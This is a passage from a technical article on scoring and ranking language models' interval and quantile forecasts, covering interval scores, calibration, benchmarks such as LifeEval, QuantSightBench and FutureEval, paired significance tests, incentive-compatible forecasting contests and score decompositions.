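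Mistakes with units do more damage, as Llama-3-8B's results in OpenEstimate showed. Suppose a model writes "20 to 50" when the answer is 35,000, because it gave the range in thousands. On a log10 scale, the range is 0.40 wide and misses the answer by 2.85. Its interval score at the 90% level is 57.3, compared with 0.40 if the units had been right. If the other 99 ranges in a set of 100 had the same relative width and contained the true answers, this one mistake would raise the average score from 0.40 to 0.97. From the average alone, the model would seem much worse at estimating its uncertainty.

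Researchers usually drop replies that contain no usable range, which can distort comparisons of the results. Hobor and colleagues found that most of these invalid replies asked for clarification or declined to estimate, which they consider appropriate when a model has little confidence. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini gave invalid replies to 33.5% of questions and Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.8%, so the coverage of the two models is not comparable. Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 15.9% at low effort, when it skipped 21.5% of the questions, and 20.9% at high effort, when it answered all of them. Hobor and colleagues attribute its better results at low effort to its having answered fewer and easier questions.

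The range also depends partly on sampling, so it changes from one run to the next. Bahaj and colleagues took three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges for each question and combined them into one, running from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. Coverage on FinQA rose from 18% to 34%, which could not have happened if the three ranges had always been identical. With nine ranges drawn from a mixture of levels, coverage reached 55%.

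The text around the question also affects coverage. In another test, Bahaj and colleagues added a suggested range, randomly generated around the right answer. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU was 69% when the suggestion began "I think the answer should be" and 64% when it cited a textbook, although neither phrase contains any information about the quantity.

Averaging the endpoints over several samples reduces the variation between runs, and the averaged range can't score worse than the samples do on average.

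For a fixed true value y, the width is linear in the endpoints. The penalty for a miss on each side is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its graph bends only upwards. The whole score is therefore a convex function of the two endpoints, and a convex function evaluated at an average is never higher than the average of its values:

score of the averaged range ≤ average score of the separate ranges

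This is true for every possible y, so it is also true of the expected score.

For example, suppose two samples at the 90% level are 20 to 50 and 40 to 70, which average to 30 to 60.

| True value | Score of 20–50 | Score of 40–70 | Average of the two | Score of 30–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 55 | 130 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 65 | 330 | 30 | 180 | 130 |

In the last row the averaged range does worse than the better sample, but nobody could have known in advance which sample would be better. If the benchmark scores logarithms, the guarantee applies to averages of the logarithms of the endpoints.

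The guarantee doesn't extend to coverage. When Bahaj and colleagues averaged three ranges per question, GPT-4o-mini's coverage fell from 60% to 57% on the medical questions and from 68% to 65% on MMLU. They took this as a sign that averaging generally doesn't help. But apart from chance differences between samples, the average interval score, which they didn't report, can't have become worse and probably improved.

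Epstein and colleagues propose a theory in which averaging is the wrong way to combine sampled ranges. In this theory, a model has a full belief, but each run uses only a randomly positioned slice of it, containing a share β of the probability, as if it were the whole. Suppose β = 0.65 and the model is asked for a 90% range. One run might use the lowest 65% of the belief and report the full belief's 3.25% and 61.75% quantiles. Another might use the highest 65% and report the 38.25% and 96.75% quantiles. Each range contains only 58.5% of the full belief, and averaging the endpoints would leave them too close together. Taking the 5% quantile of all the lower endpoints and the 95% quantile of all the upper endpoints would recover the right range for any value of β.

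The theory explains why coverage hardly rises at high levels. It says that a range holds a probability of β times its stated level, so with β = 0.65 coverage rises only from 58.5% at the 90% level to 64% at the 99% level. It also predicts 39% coverage at the 60% level, and coverage can never exceed the stated level if the underlying belief is calibrated. But GPT-4o-mini's 60% ranges on MMLU covered 69% without step-by-step reasoning and 81% with it. Either the model's belief was far too wide on those questions, which is hard to reconcile with its low coverage at 95%, or the theory fails at lower levels. A simpler possibility is that the model gives roughly the same range regardless of the level.

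### Narrow ranges in conversation

People do something similar. In typical experiments, their 90% ranges contain the truth 40% to 60% of the time, and the widths barely change with the confidence level requested. One explanation is that people answer as they would in conversation, where a range has to be informative as well as true. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five doesn't say "between five and eight", even though that range is more likely to contain the actual time.

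Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied this preference in the 1990s. In one comparison, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The number at the time was 159, so only the wide range contained it, but about 90% of participants preferred the narrow one.

Whether a narrow range that misses the true value gets a better interval score than a wide one that contains it can depend on the stated confidence level. Suppose the narrow range is 10 wide and misses by 9, and the wide one is 250 wide. Lower scores are better, so at the 90% level the narrow range wins, with 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250. At the 95% level the penalty for missing doubles, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide one wins. People who prefer the narrow range are therefore not always wrong, but they are mistaken to apply that preference whatever level the question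 states.

Yaniv and Foster described such preferences with a rule that weighs error against width. In a simple version, a range with midpoint m and width g has the loss

|y − m|/g + k ln g

where k sets the value of being informative. For a forecaster with a bell-curve belief and k = 0.5, the best width is 1.6 standard deviations, and the range contains the truth 58% of the time. The width grows in proportion to the forecaster's uncertainty, but the requested level doesn't appear in the formula at all. A forecaster who followed this rule would give wider ranges on harder questions and identical ranges at 60% and 95%, much as Bahaj and colleagues believe their two models did.

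Other experiments on people fit this account. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people were asked for the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they were asked for each end in a separate question. The two requests are logically the same, but a person naming a single bound doesn't make the answer more informative by moving it inwards. In another experiment, participants gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right. They said about six on average, so they were not 90% confident in their own ranges.

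For language models, most of this is conjecture. There is evidence that some models' coverage hardly changes with the confidence level, and that newer models' ranges widen too little as the level rises. These models also learn from human text, in which people rarely state ranges wide enough to be right nine times out of ten. A model that imitated such text would attach "90%" to narrow ranges even if it had no preference for informative ones.

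Training on human ratings could strengthen the habit if raters like confident answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, raise this possibility for stated probabilities but didn't test it. To test it for ranges, researchers would need to compare the same model's ranges before and after such training, or at least show that raters prefer a narrow range that excludes the true value to a wide one that contains it.

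The experiments on people also suggest easier tests. If a model's ranges are narrow because of a conversational habit, asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles in separate conversations should produce wider ranges than asking for both at once. When asked how many of its 90% ranges are right, the model should also give an estimate below 90%. If the ranges are narrow because the model's belief is too narrow, asking separately should make little difference to their width, and the estimate should be close to 90%.

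### Fixing the range and asking for the probability

In the reverse request, the questioner fixes the width of the range and the model states the probability that the truth lies inside. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that does this. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The US Social Security Administration's life expectancy tables give the actual probability for any guess, so a scorer can check each stated probability without counting hits over many questions.

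The best guess and the stated probability each have a proper score. The best guess is the centre of the range that holds the most probability for the given width. Brehmer and Gneiting call this range the modal interval. They proved that, unlike the shortest 90% range, it can be elicited, and that the only suitable score, apart from trivial changes, counts how often the outcome falls inside the range. The Brier score can then grade the stated probability.

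The eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, guessed well. The best possible guesses would have been within the required distance 56.8% of the time on average. The five models marketed as reasoning models reached 54.2%, and the other six reached 52.8%. The models' stated probabilities were less accurate, because they were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. On average, they gave a 34.2% probability of being within one year, but 9.6% of their guesses were that close. For being within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%.

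The averages hide large differences between models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose with the difficulty of the question. A slope near 1 means the stated probability hardly changed with difficulty, and a slope near 0 means it adjusted almost fully.

| Model | Average stated probability | Average actual probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
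| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same probability whether it had one year of leeway or 20, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted their probabilities almost as much as they should have. At least some models can therefore connect the width of a range with its probability. This counts against Bahaj and colleagues' suggestion that language models may not understand confidence. Lifespans are an easy case, though, because their distribution is well known, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the published tables in training.

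The result for wide ranges is the opposite of what studies usually find when they ask models for ranges directly. If a model assigns 80% to ranges that contain the true value 92% of the time, and it answers direct requests for 80% ranges consistently, those ranges will be too wide. Yet studies that request ranges at high confidence levels have mostly found them too narrow. Experiments on people show the same contrast. People are underconfident when they state probabilities on easy questions, but the ranges they state are too narrow. The comparison between models is only suggestive because the questions differ. A clean test would ask the same model for a range on each question, then show it that range in a new conversation and ask how likely the range is to contain the true value.

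Such a test would need care, because stated probabilities have faults too. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the probabilities from the models not marketed for reasoning were multiples of 5%, so rounding could easily hide small differences between ranges. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", along with replies that a program couldn't read, and then kept only the questions that every model had answered. In one of their other tests, made up of logic problems from law school entrance exams, this left 86 of the 230 questions.

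The probability a model gives a range may also depend on whose range it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an experiment where models gave a probability for each of four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the method of measuring confidence, when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and about 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's. If the same is true of ranges, a model will give a higher probability to "20 to 50" when it appears as the model's own earlier answer than when a user proposes it.

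## Turning scores into a ranking of models

The interval score grades one range on one question. To rank models, researchers have to put quantities in different units on a common scale, combine the scores from hundreds of questions into one number per model, and then work out whether the gap between two models could be due to luck.

### A common scale

Large quantities dominate an average of raw scores, so evaluators usually take the logarithm of both endpoints and of the true value before computing the interval score. The score then depends only on ratios, so "20 to 50" counts as being as wide as "20 million to 50 million", and a miss by a factor of two adds the same penalty on either question.

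The log interval score is still proper, because the logarithm of a forecaster's 5% quantile is the 5% quantile of the logarithm. Epstein and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and Gneiting and Raftery had already proved that any nondecreasing function keeps the score proper.

Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers. A model can't answer "0 to 3" for the number of deaths in a storm, because that range is infinitely wide on a log scale. One QuantSightBench question is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. A forecaster who thought a surplus possible would need a negative lower end, which the formula can't score. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

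Gneiting and Raftery's result also allows functions that handle zero. The logarithm of one plus the quantity is a simple choice for counts, and the inverse hyperbolic sine also accepts negative numbers. Both behave like a logarithm for large values and like the raw number near zero, so the choice of unit matters again. Under the first function, a range of "0 to 3" deaths has a width of 1.39, but the same range in thousands, "0 to 0.003", has a width of 0.003.

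Scores computed on the logarithms of percentages also depend on whether the question is about an event or its opposite. Suppose a model's 90% range for a death rate is 0.5% to 1%, and the true rate is 0.2%. With natural logarithms, the range scores 19.0. The same forecast stated as a survival rate is 99% to 99.5%, the true rate is 99.8%, and the score is 0.07. An evaluator could avoid this by using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives both versions the same score.

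### Dividing by the true value

Another way to remove units is to divide each score by the true value. This turns absolute error into the absolute percentage error that many businesses use, but it changes which answer is best.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, and has to state one number.

| Number stated | Expected absolute error | Expected absolute error divided by the truth |
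|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 63 | 36 |

Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, 10. Once the error is divided by the true value, the best answer is 1, the lowest value the forecaster considers possible. This is because an answer that is too high when the truth is 1 is penalized a hundred times as much per unit of error as an answer that is too low when the truth is 100. The forecaster should therefore answer as if the three values had probabilities of 90.1%, 9.0% and 0.9%, which are the original probabilities divided by the values and rescaled to add up to 100%. Gneiting shows that weighting a score by the outcome generally shifts the best answer in this way.

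Dividing the interval score by the truth also rewards forecasters for stating ranges lower than they believe. The forecaster's honest central 90% range is 1 to 100, which has an expected score of 36.6 after the division. The range 1 to 10 has a better (lower) expected score of 9.3, although the forecaster gives it only a two in three chance of containing the truth. The pennies forecaster, whose honest range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, would do best to divide both ends by about seven, which would give a range with about a 60% chance of containing the truth.

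Dividing all possible scores on a question by the same positive number doesn't change which report is best, as long as that number is fixed before anyone knows the answer. For example, a scorer could divide each score on the 2025 silver deficit by the 2024 deficit.

### QuantSightBench

QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) is a large test of this kind. A program wrote its 1,000 questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the questions, 258 cover business, finance and technology, and 185 cover politics. Qin and Andriushchenko chose 11 models with documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

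The models answered in three settings. In the first they saw only the question, and in the second they also got background information. In the third they could search about 320,000 news articles without limit. The main results use the search setting and 90% ranges. Coverage ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%.

Qin and Andriushchenko also averaged the log interval score over the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.32. Assuming natural logarithms, a model whose ranges always contained the answer would get the same score if the top of each range were about 1,500 times the bottom. GPT-5.4's ranges were probably far narrower than that, so most of its score must come from penalties for misses.

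Search helped most models, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had lower coverage with search than without it. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of answers with search and between 76.0% and 78.4% with background information alone, depending on how much reasoning it did. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model took one round of searching to 65% where it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko reasonably attribute this to models searching longer on harder questions.

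### When coverage and score disagree

Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that newer models in a family generally have better coverage. In the search setting, GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Opus 4.6 also had a better interval score than GPT-5.4 (7.00 against 7.32), despite lower coverage (73.6% against 75.3%).

A model can have lower coverage and a better score if its misses are smaller. Suppose two models give ranges with an average width of 1 on the log scale. One covers 75.3% of answers and misses the rest by 1.2 on average, and the other covers 74.6% and misses by 1.0. Their scores are 6.9 and 6.1, so the second is clearly better. Their coverage differs by only seven questions in a thousand. If exactly one model's range contained the answer on 100 of those thousand questions, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

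Qin and Andriushchenko attribute GPT-5.1's advantage to concentrating its ranges around plausible outcomes, while GPT-5.4 compensates with wider ones. They say Sonnet 4.5, which has 68.0% coverage and a relatively high score, gives wide ranges that still miss. Coverage and average score can't establish either explanation, because narrow ranges that miss by a long way would produce the same two numbers. Reporting the average width and the average penalty separately would show whether the explanations are correct.

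The experiment on reasoning effort, run with background information and no search, contains larger disagreements. Gemini 3 Pro had no medium setting.

| Model | Coverage at low, medium and high effort | Log interval score at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 78.4%, 76.0% | 7.43, 6.97, 7.42 |
| Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 69.7%, 72.6% | 7.45, 7.05, 6.74 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 71.4%, 72.7% | 8.35, 8.12, 7.80 |
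| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, –, 65.0% | 8.62, –, 8.29 |

At low effort, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 had almost the same score, although GPT-5.1's ranges covered nearly 12 percentage points more of the answers. At high effort, Opus 4.5 had the best score of the four models but only the third-best coverage. More reasoning improved both measures for every model except GPT-5.1, which did best at medium effort. Anyone ranking these models therefore has to specify the effort setting as well as the measure.

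### Large answers

Coverage also fell as the true answer grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those. The log interval score exceeded 10 for most models on the largest answers and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale.

Grouping questions by the true answer can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives a calibrated 90% range of 1,000 to 100,000 on each of 100 questions. About five answers will be above 100,000, and the range's coverage on those questions will be zero. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on judging forecasts of extreme events, is named after this kind of problem.

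The effect would also lower coverage on the smallest answers, but Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage declined steadily from small answers to large ones, so the effect probably isn't the whole explanation. Small whole numbers are also easier to cover, because rounding tends to make ranges for them generous. Grouping the questions by the model's own median, which the prompt already requests, would be a fairer test because the model states it before anyone knows the answer.

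### Changing the level or leaving it out

Qin and Andriushchenko also compared ranges at 80%, 90% and 95%. The score improved at higher levels for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and they say widening the ranges reduced the penalties by more than it added in width. If they used each level's own penalty, this would be a remarkable result, because a unit of missed distance adds 10 to the score at the 80% level and 40 at the 95% level. The average missed distance would have had to shrink by more than three-quarters. If they kept the 90% penalty throughout, a much smaller reduction would have been enough.

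In another test the prompt asked for a prediction interval without naming a level, and the scorers graded the answers as 90% ranges.

| Model | Coverage, 90% named | Coverage, no level named | Score, 90% named | Score, no level named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 7.32 | 11.44 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 67.0% | 7.00 | 10.71 |

Calibration compares coverage with a stated level, so it can't be judged for ranges without a named level, which Qin and Andriushchenko describe as less calibrated. Scientists often report a result plus or minus one standard deviation, which is a 68% range for a bell curve. A model that gave ranges of that kind would have been almost perfectly calibrated here. Gneiting says that, in general, a score has to suit the instruction the forecaster received, so people who want 90% ranges should ask for them.

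The rise in the scores is surprisingly large. If the errors followed a bell curve, the fall in GPT-5.4's coverage would raise its score by about 12%, but the score rose by 56%, so some of the misses must have been very large.

### Extreme misses

Very large misses can decide a ranking. At the 99% level, a miss adds 200 points to the score for each unit of distance, and the FermiEval benchmark measures distance in powers of ten. On its 500 test questions, a single miss by ten orders of magnitude adds 200 × 10 / 500 = 4 points to a model's average. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 321.91 and Grok 4 Fast averaged 318.56, a gap of 3.35, so one badly misread question or one wrong entry in the answer key could reverse their order. Misses that large are possible because the answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

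Ranking models by their median score ignores the worst answers, but it rewards ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs all follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Honest 90% ranges have a median score of 3.29, because most of them contain the truth and their score is then just their width. Ranges that extend 0.67 on each side contain the truth half the time and have a median score of 1.35, which is the best possible. A benchmark that ranked models by the median would therefore favour 50% ranges labelled as 90%. The median is still useful next to the average, since a large difference between them shows that a few questions dominate the average.

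### Testing a difference

To find out whether a gap between two models could be luck, evaluators can compare them question by question. For each of N questions, they subtract one model's score from the other's to get a difference dᵢ, and then calculate

t = average of the dᵢ / (standard deviation of the dᵢ / √N)

If the models were equally good and N were large, a value above about 2 or below about −2 would arise by chance roughly 5% of the time. For forecasts made over time, economists and meteorologists use a version called the Diebold-Mariano test, which allows for correlation between successive errors.

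Pairing helps because hard questions usually raise both models' scores. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9, and the averages differ by 1. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives a t of 0.8, which would be read as no evidence of a difference. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 8.9, so the same gap gives a t of 2.5.

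The test also shows when a ranking depends on one answer. If two models tie on 499 questions and one of them misses by ten orders of magnitude on the last, their average scores differ by 4 and the standard error is also 4. However large the miss is, t is exactly 1. With a handful of extreme misses, though, the test becomes unreliable, because it assumes that the average difference roughly follows a bell curve. It also counts several questions about the same event as separate evidence, when they are closer to one question.

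Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed tests for forecasts from models that may be wrong about how the world works, which is usually the case. Such tests cannot make up for a bad scoring rule. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulated five forecasters. Three had the same information, but only one of them, HighInfoHannah, used it correctly. The CRPS and the logarithmic score ranked her first, but an improper linear score ranked PessimisticPenny first. The difference between every pair of forecasters was statistically significant under each rule, including the improper one.

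### FutureEval

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots (programs built around language models) forecast on 297 questions. Outside developers competing for prizes entered 111 of the bots, and the others were Metaculus' own. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another.

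The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead, so the result is compatible with either team being better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points in the summer season. Equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind.

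Only 21 of the shared questions in spring asked for a number on a continuous scale. The bots scored an average of 3.47 points higher on these. They had trailed by 23.2 points on numeric questions in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus gave no confidence interval because the sample was small and the differences didn't follow a bell curve, and it warned readers not to rely much on the result.

The professionals had the better score on 64% of the shared spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team were equally likely to win any question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. So the professionals quite clearly won more often, but they were not clearly ahead on average. The average is the better basis for a ranking because a count of wins is not a proper score, even when it is based on one.

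In a separate ranking, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, which used different language models but mostly the same prompt. The bot using GPT-5.1 came first, averaging 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). The bot using DeepSeek v3.1 came twelfth, averaging 5.9 (1.8 to 10.0). These intervals overlap, so the exact order of the top twelve means little, though overlap doesn't prove that two bots are equal. A paired test would compare them more precisely.

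Metaculus ranks bots in the main tournament by total points because a bot with few answers can reach a high average by luck. A bot gets zero for any question it skips. Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average of the ten leading bots but came fifth because it answered fewer questions.

### Two proper scores and two rankings

FutureEval ranks participants with a logarithmic score rather than the interval score or the CRPS. For a numeric question, each participant submits a full distribution, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the basic score as the logarithm of the probability density at the true value. The rankings use the peer score, which is 100 times a participant's average lead over the others, apart from some rescaling. Metaculus adds a constant density of 0.01 to every forecast so that no miss gets an infinite penalty. This makes the score very slightly improper, since a forecaster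 could gain by submitting a distribution a little sharper than its belief to offset the added density.

Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed near, but not at, the true value. Metaculus considered scores that give this credit and listed it as one of their benefits.

Even two versions of the interval score can rank models differently. Both averages in the next table come from proper scores for the same pair of quantiles, at the 90% level.

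| Model | Range when the truth is 10 | Range when the truth is 1,000,000 | Average raw score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 12 | 500,000 to 900,000 | 1,200,002 | 1.55 |
| B | 20 to 40 | 800,000 to 1,300,000 | 250,110 | 7.52 |

Model B does much better than model A on the raw score but much worse on the log score. B is the better choice for someone budgeting for the total of the two quantities, while A is better for someone who cares about getting each one roughly right.

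Asking more questions would not necessarily remove such disagreements. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) showed that all the proper scores for a task must rank two forecasters the same way in the long run if one knows everything the other knows and more, both use their information correctly, and neither has to estimate anything from limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Two language models with different training data and different faults are very unlikely to meet all three.

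Patton simulated daily stock returns with one forecaster who knew each day's average return and another who knew how volatile the day would be. For the 5% quantile, the lower end of a 90% range, the volatility forecaster won under every loss he tried. For the 25% quantile, the lower end of a 50% range, the winner depended on the loss. The ranking of real forecasts of American inflation also depended on the loss. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff beat a panel of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers, but the order changed under losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Patton also cites an earlier example by Merkle and Steyvers, in which two proper scores ranked forecasts of yes-or-no events differently.

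He advises telling forecasters exactly which score they will face, since naming the quantile is not enough. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that evaluators should choose the score before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that favours a particular forecaster. If evaluators know how much different errors would harm the people who use the forecasts, the score should reflect that harm. In other cases, the best choice is an open problem.

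Sometimes one forecaster is ahead under every suitable score, which *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls dominance. A benchmark can partly check for dominance by publishing each model's results under both the raw and the log interval score, or by releasing the ranges so that others can rescore them.

### Playing to win

A proper score encourages honesty in a forecaster who wants a low expected loss. But many contests reward only the top places, so a contestant may have a better chance of winning with a dishonest forecast.

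*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By stating 95% instead, the first forecaster gets the better score whenever the event does happen, which that forecaster considers 80% likely.

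A forecaster can improve its chance of outscoring a rival on a single question by slightly narrowing its range. Suppose two forecasters share the same correct belief, and one gives the honest 90% range while the other makes its range very slightly narrower at both ends. The narrower range scores better whenever the truth falls inside both ranges, which is almost 90% of the time. The advantage mostly disappears over many questions. With 100 independent questions, the narrower ranges win if fewer than ten miss, which happens 45% of the time, and lose if more than ten miss, which happens 42% of the time.

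Witkowski and colleagues describe a real contestant who thought this way, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Even in a long contest, a forecaster can sometimes gain by hedging. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, studied a forecaster that knows each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while its rivals know nothing and say 50%. Under squared error, an honest forecaster loses to these rivals if fewer than 70% of the events turn out the more likely way. A forecaster that says 70% and 30% instead loses only if fewer than 60% do. Hedging worsens its average score but makes it more likely to beat them. The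 gain is tiny, since with 32 events the honest forecaster would lose fewer than one in a thousand contests. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will stay roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking one winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better proper score buys a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each one's chance is

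½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

A forecaster can't control its rival's score, so it can only raise its chance of winning by raising its own expected score, which is highest when it reports honestly. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the forecaster that believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it says 95%. The drawback is that the prize on a single event is close to a coin toss. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that this picks the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

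A language model answering a benchmark question usually has no information about its rivals, so the tactics are more likely to come from the developer who writes its prompt or adjusts its answers. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each participant's total points, which makes risk attractive. If the prize pool and the other participants' totals stay fixed, a developer with an even chance of 500 or 1,500 points can expect roughly 25% more money than one who is sure of 1,000. Metaculus calls the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, because a participant's total then varies little relative to its size. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, the separate model leaderboard runs every major model on a fixed prompt, which leaves developers less room for tactics.

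## Separating poor calibration from lack of knowledge

An overprecise forecaster can get a better interval score than a calibrated one whose estimates are less accurate, as the earlier comparison with the climatological forecaster showed. To see how much more accurate its estimates must be, suppose two models give 90% ranges, and their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 for model A and 2 for model B. Model B's ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, as they should. Model A's ranges extend only one standard deviation on each side of its estimate, so they contain the true value only 68% of the time.

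| Model | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (overprecise) | 1 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| B (calibrated) | 2 | 90% | 6.58 | 1.67 | 8.25 |

Model A wins easily, although its ranges miss more than three times as often as they should.

The expected score of a correct 90% range is 4.125 times the standard deviation. A calibrated model therefore has the same expected score as A when its standard deviation is 5.33/4.125, or about 1.29, so A's overprecision worsens its score as much as errors 29% larger would. If A were more overprecise and its ranges extended only half a standard deviation on each side, they would cover 38% of answers and have an expected score of 8.91, which is worse than B's.

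### Three parts of an average score

To find out why a model scored as it did, an evaluator can compare its ranges with two other sets. The first is a recalibrated version of the model's own ranges, in which the evaluator replaces each range with the best one for all the questions that received it. The second gives every question the same range, chosen to suit the answers as a whole. The average score then splits into three parts:

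average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the single range, and it depends only on the questions. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated ranges score than the single range, so it measures how much information the model's ranges carry. Miscalibration is how much worse the original ranges score than the recalibrated ones.

Suppose the true answers in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each model's errors are unrelated to its estimates.

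| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41.25 | 37.13 | 1.21 | 5.33 |
| Model B | 41.25 | 33.00 | 0 | 8.25 |
| Same range for every question | 41.25 | 0 | 0 | 41.25 |

Model A loses 1.21 points through overprecision but gains 4.13 over B through better knowledge.

Murphy introduced the first split of this kind in 1973, for the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on ten days, of which six are wet, and a 20% chance on ten other days, of which two are wet. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.22. Replacing 80% with the observed 60% lowers the score to 0.20, so miscalibration is 0.02. Forecasting the overall frequency of 40% every day would score 0.24, which is the uncertainty. Discrimination is the difference between 0.24 and 0.20, or 0.04. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies Murphy's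 split to the probabilities that a Claude Opus model gave for events on prediction markets.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that the same method works for quantile losses. The interval score is a multiple of the sum of two quantile losses, one for each end of the range, so an evaluator could split the loss at each end separately. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, instead recalibrate both ends together. They tested their method on 1,000 simulated outcomes, using the ideal and climatological forecasters described earlier and several flawed ones. The climatological forecaster, which always gives the same range, had zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, and it scored 5.92, against 4.23 for the ideal forecaster.

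Coverage can miss miscalibration. Another of their forecasters blends the correct bell curve with one shifted a unit up or down at random. Its 90% ranges covered 89% of outcomes because the errors in the two directions cancelled out, but the split still showed some miscalibration.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found a real counterpart to models A and B in finance. They examined daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on an American stock index future from 2008 to the start of 2022. Banks use such quantiles to measure risk. The forecasting methods included HAR, which uses price movements within each day; GARCH, a standard model of volatility; and historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 trading days.

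| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.270 | 1.831 | 4.018 |
| GARCH | 0.148 | 1.638 | 4.089 |
| Historical simulation | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.114 |

*Uncertainty is 5.579 for all three.*

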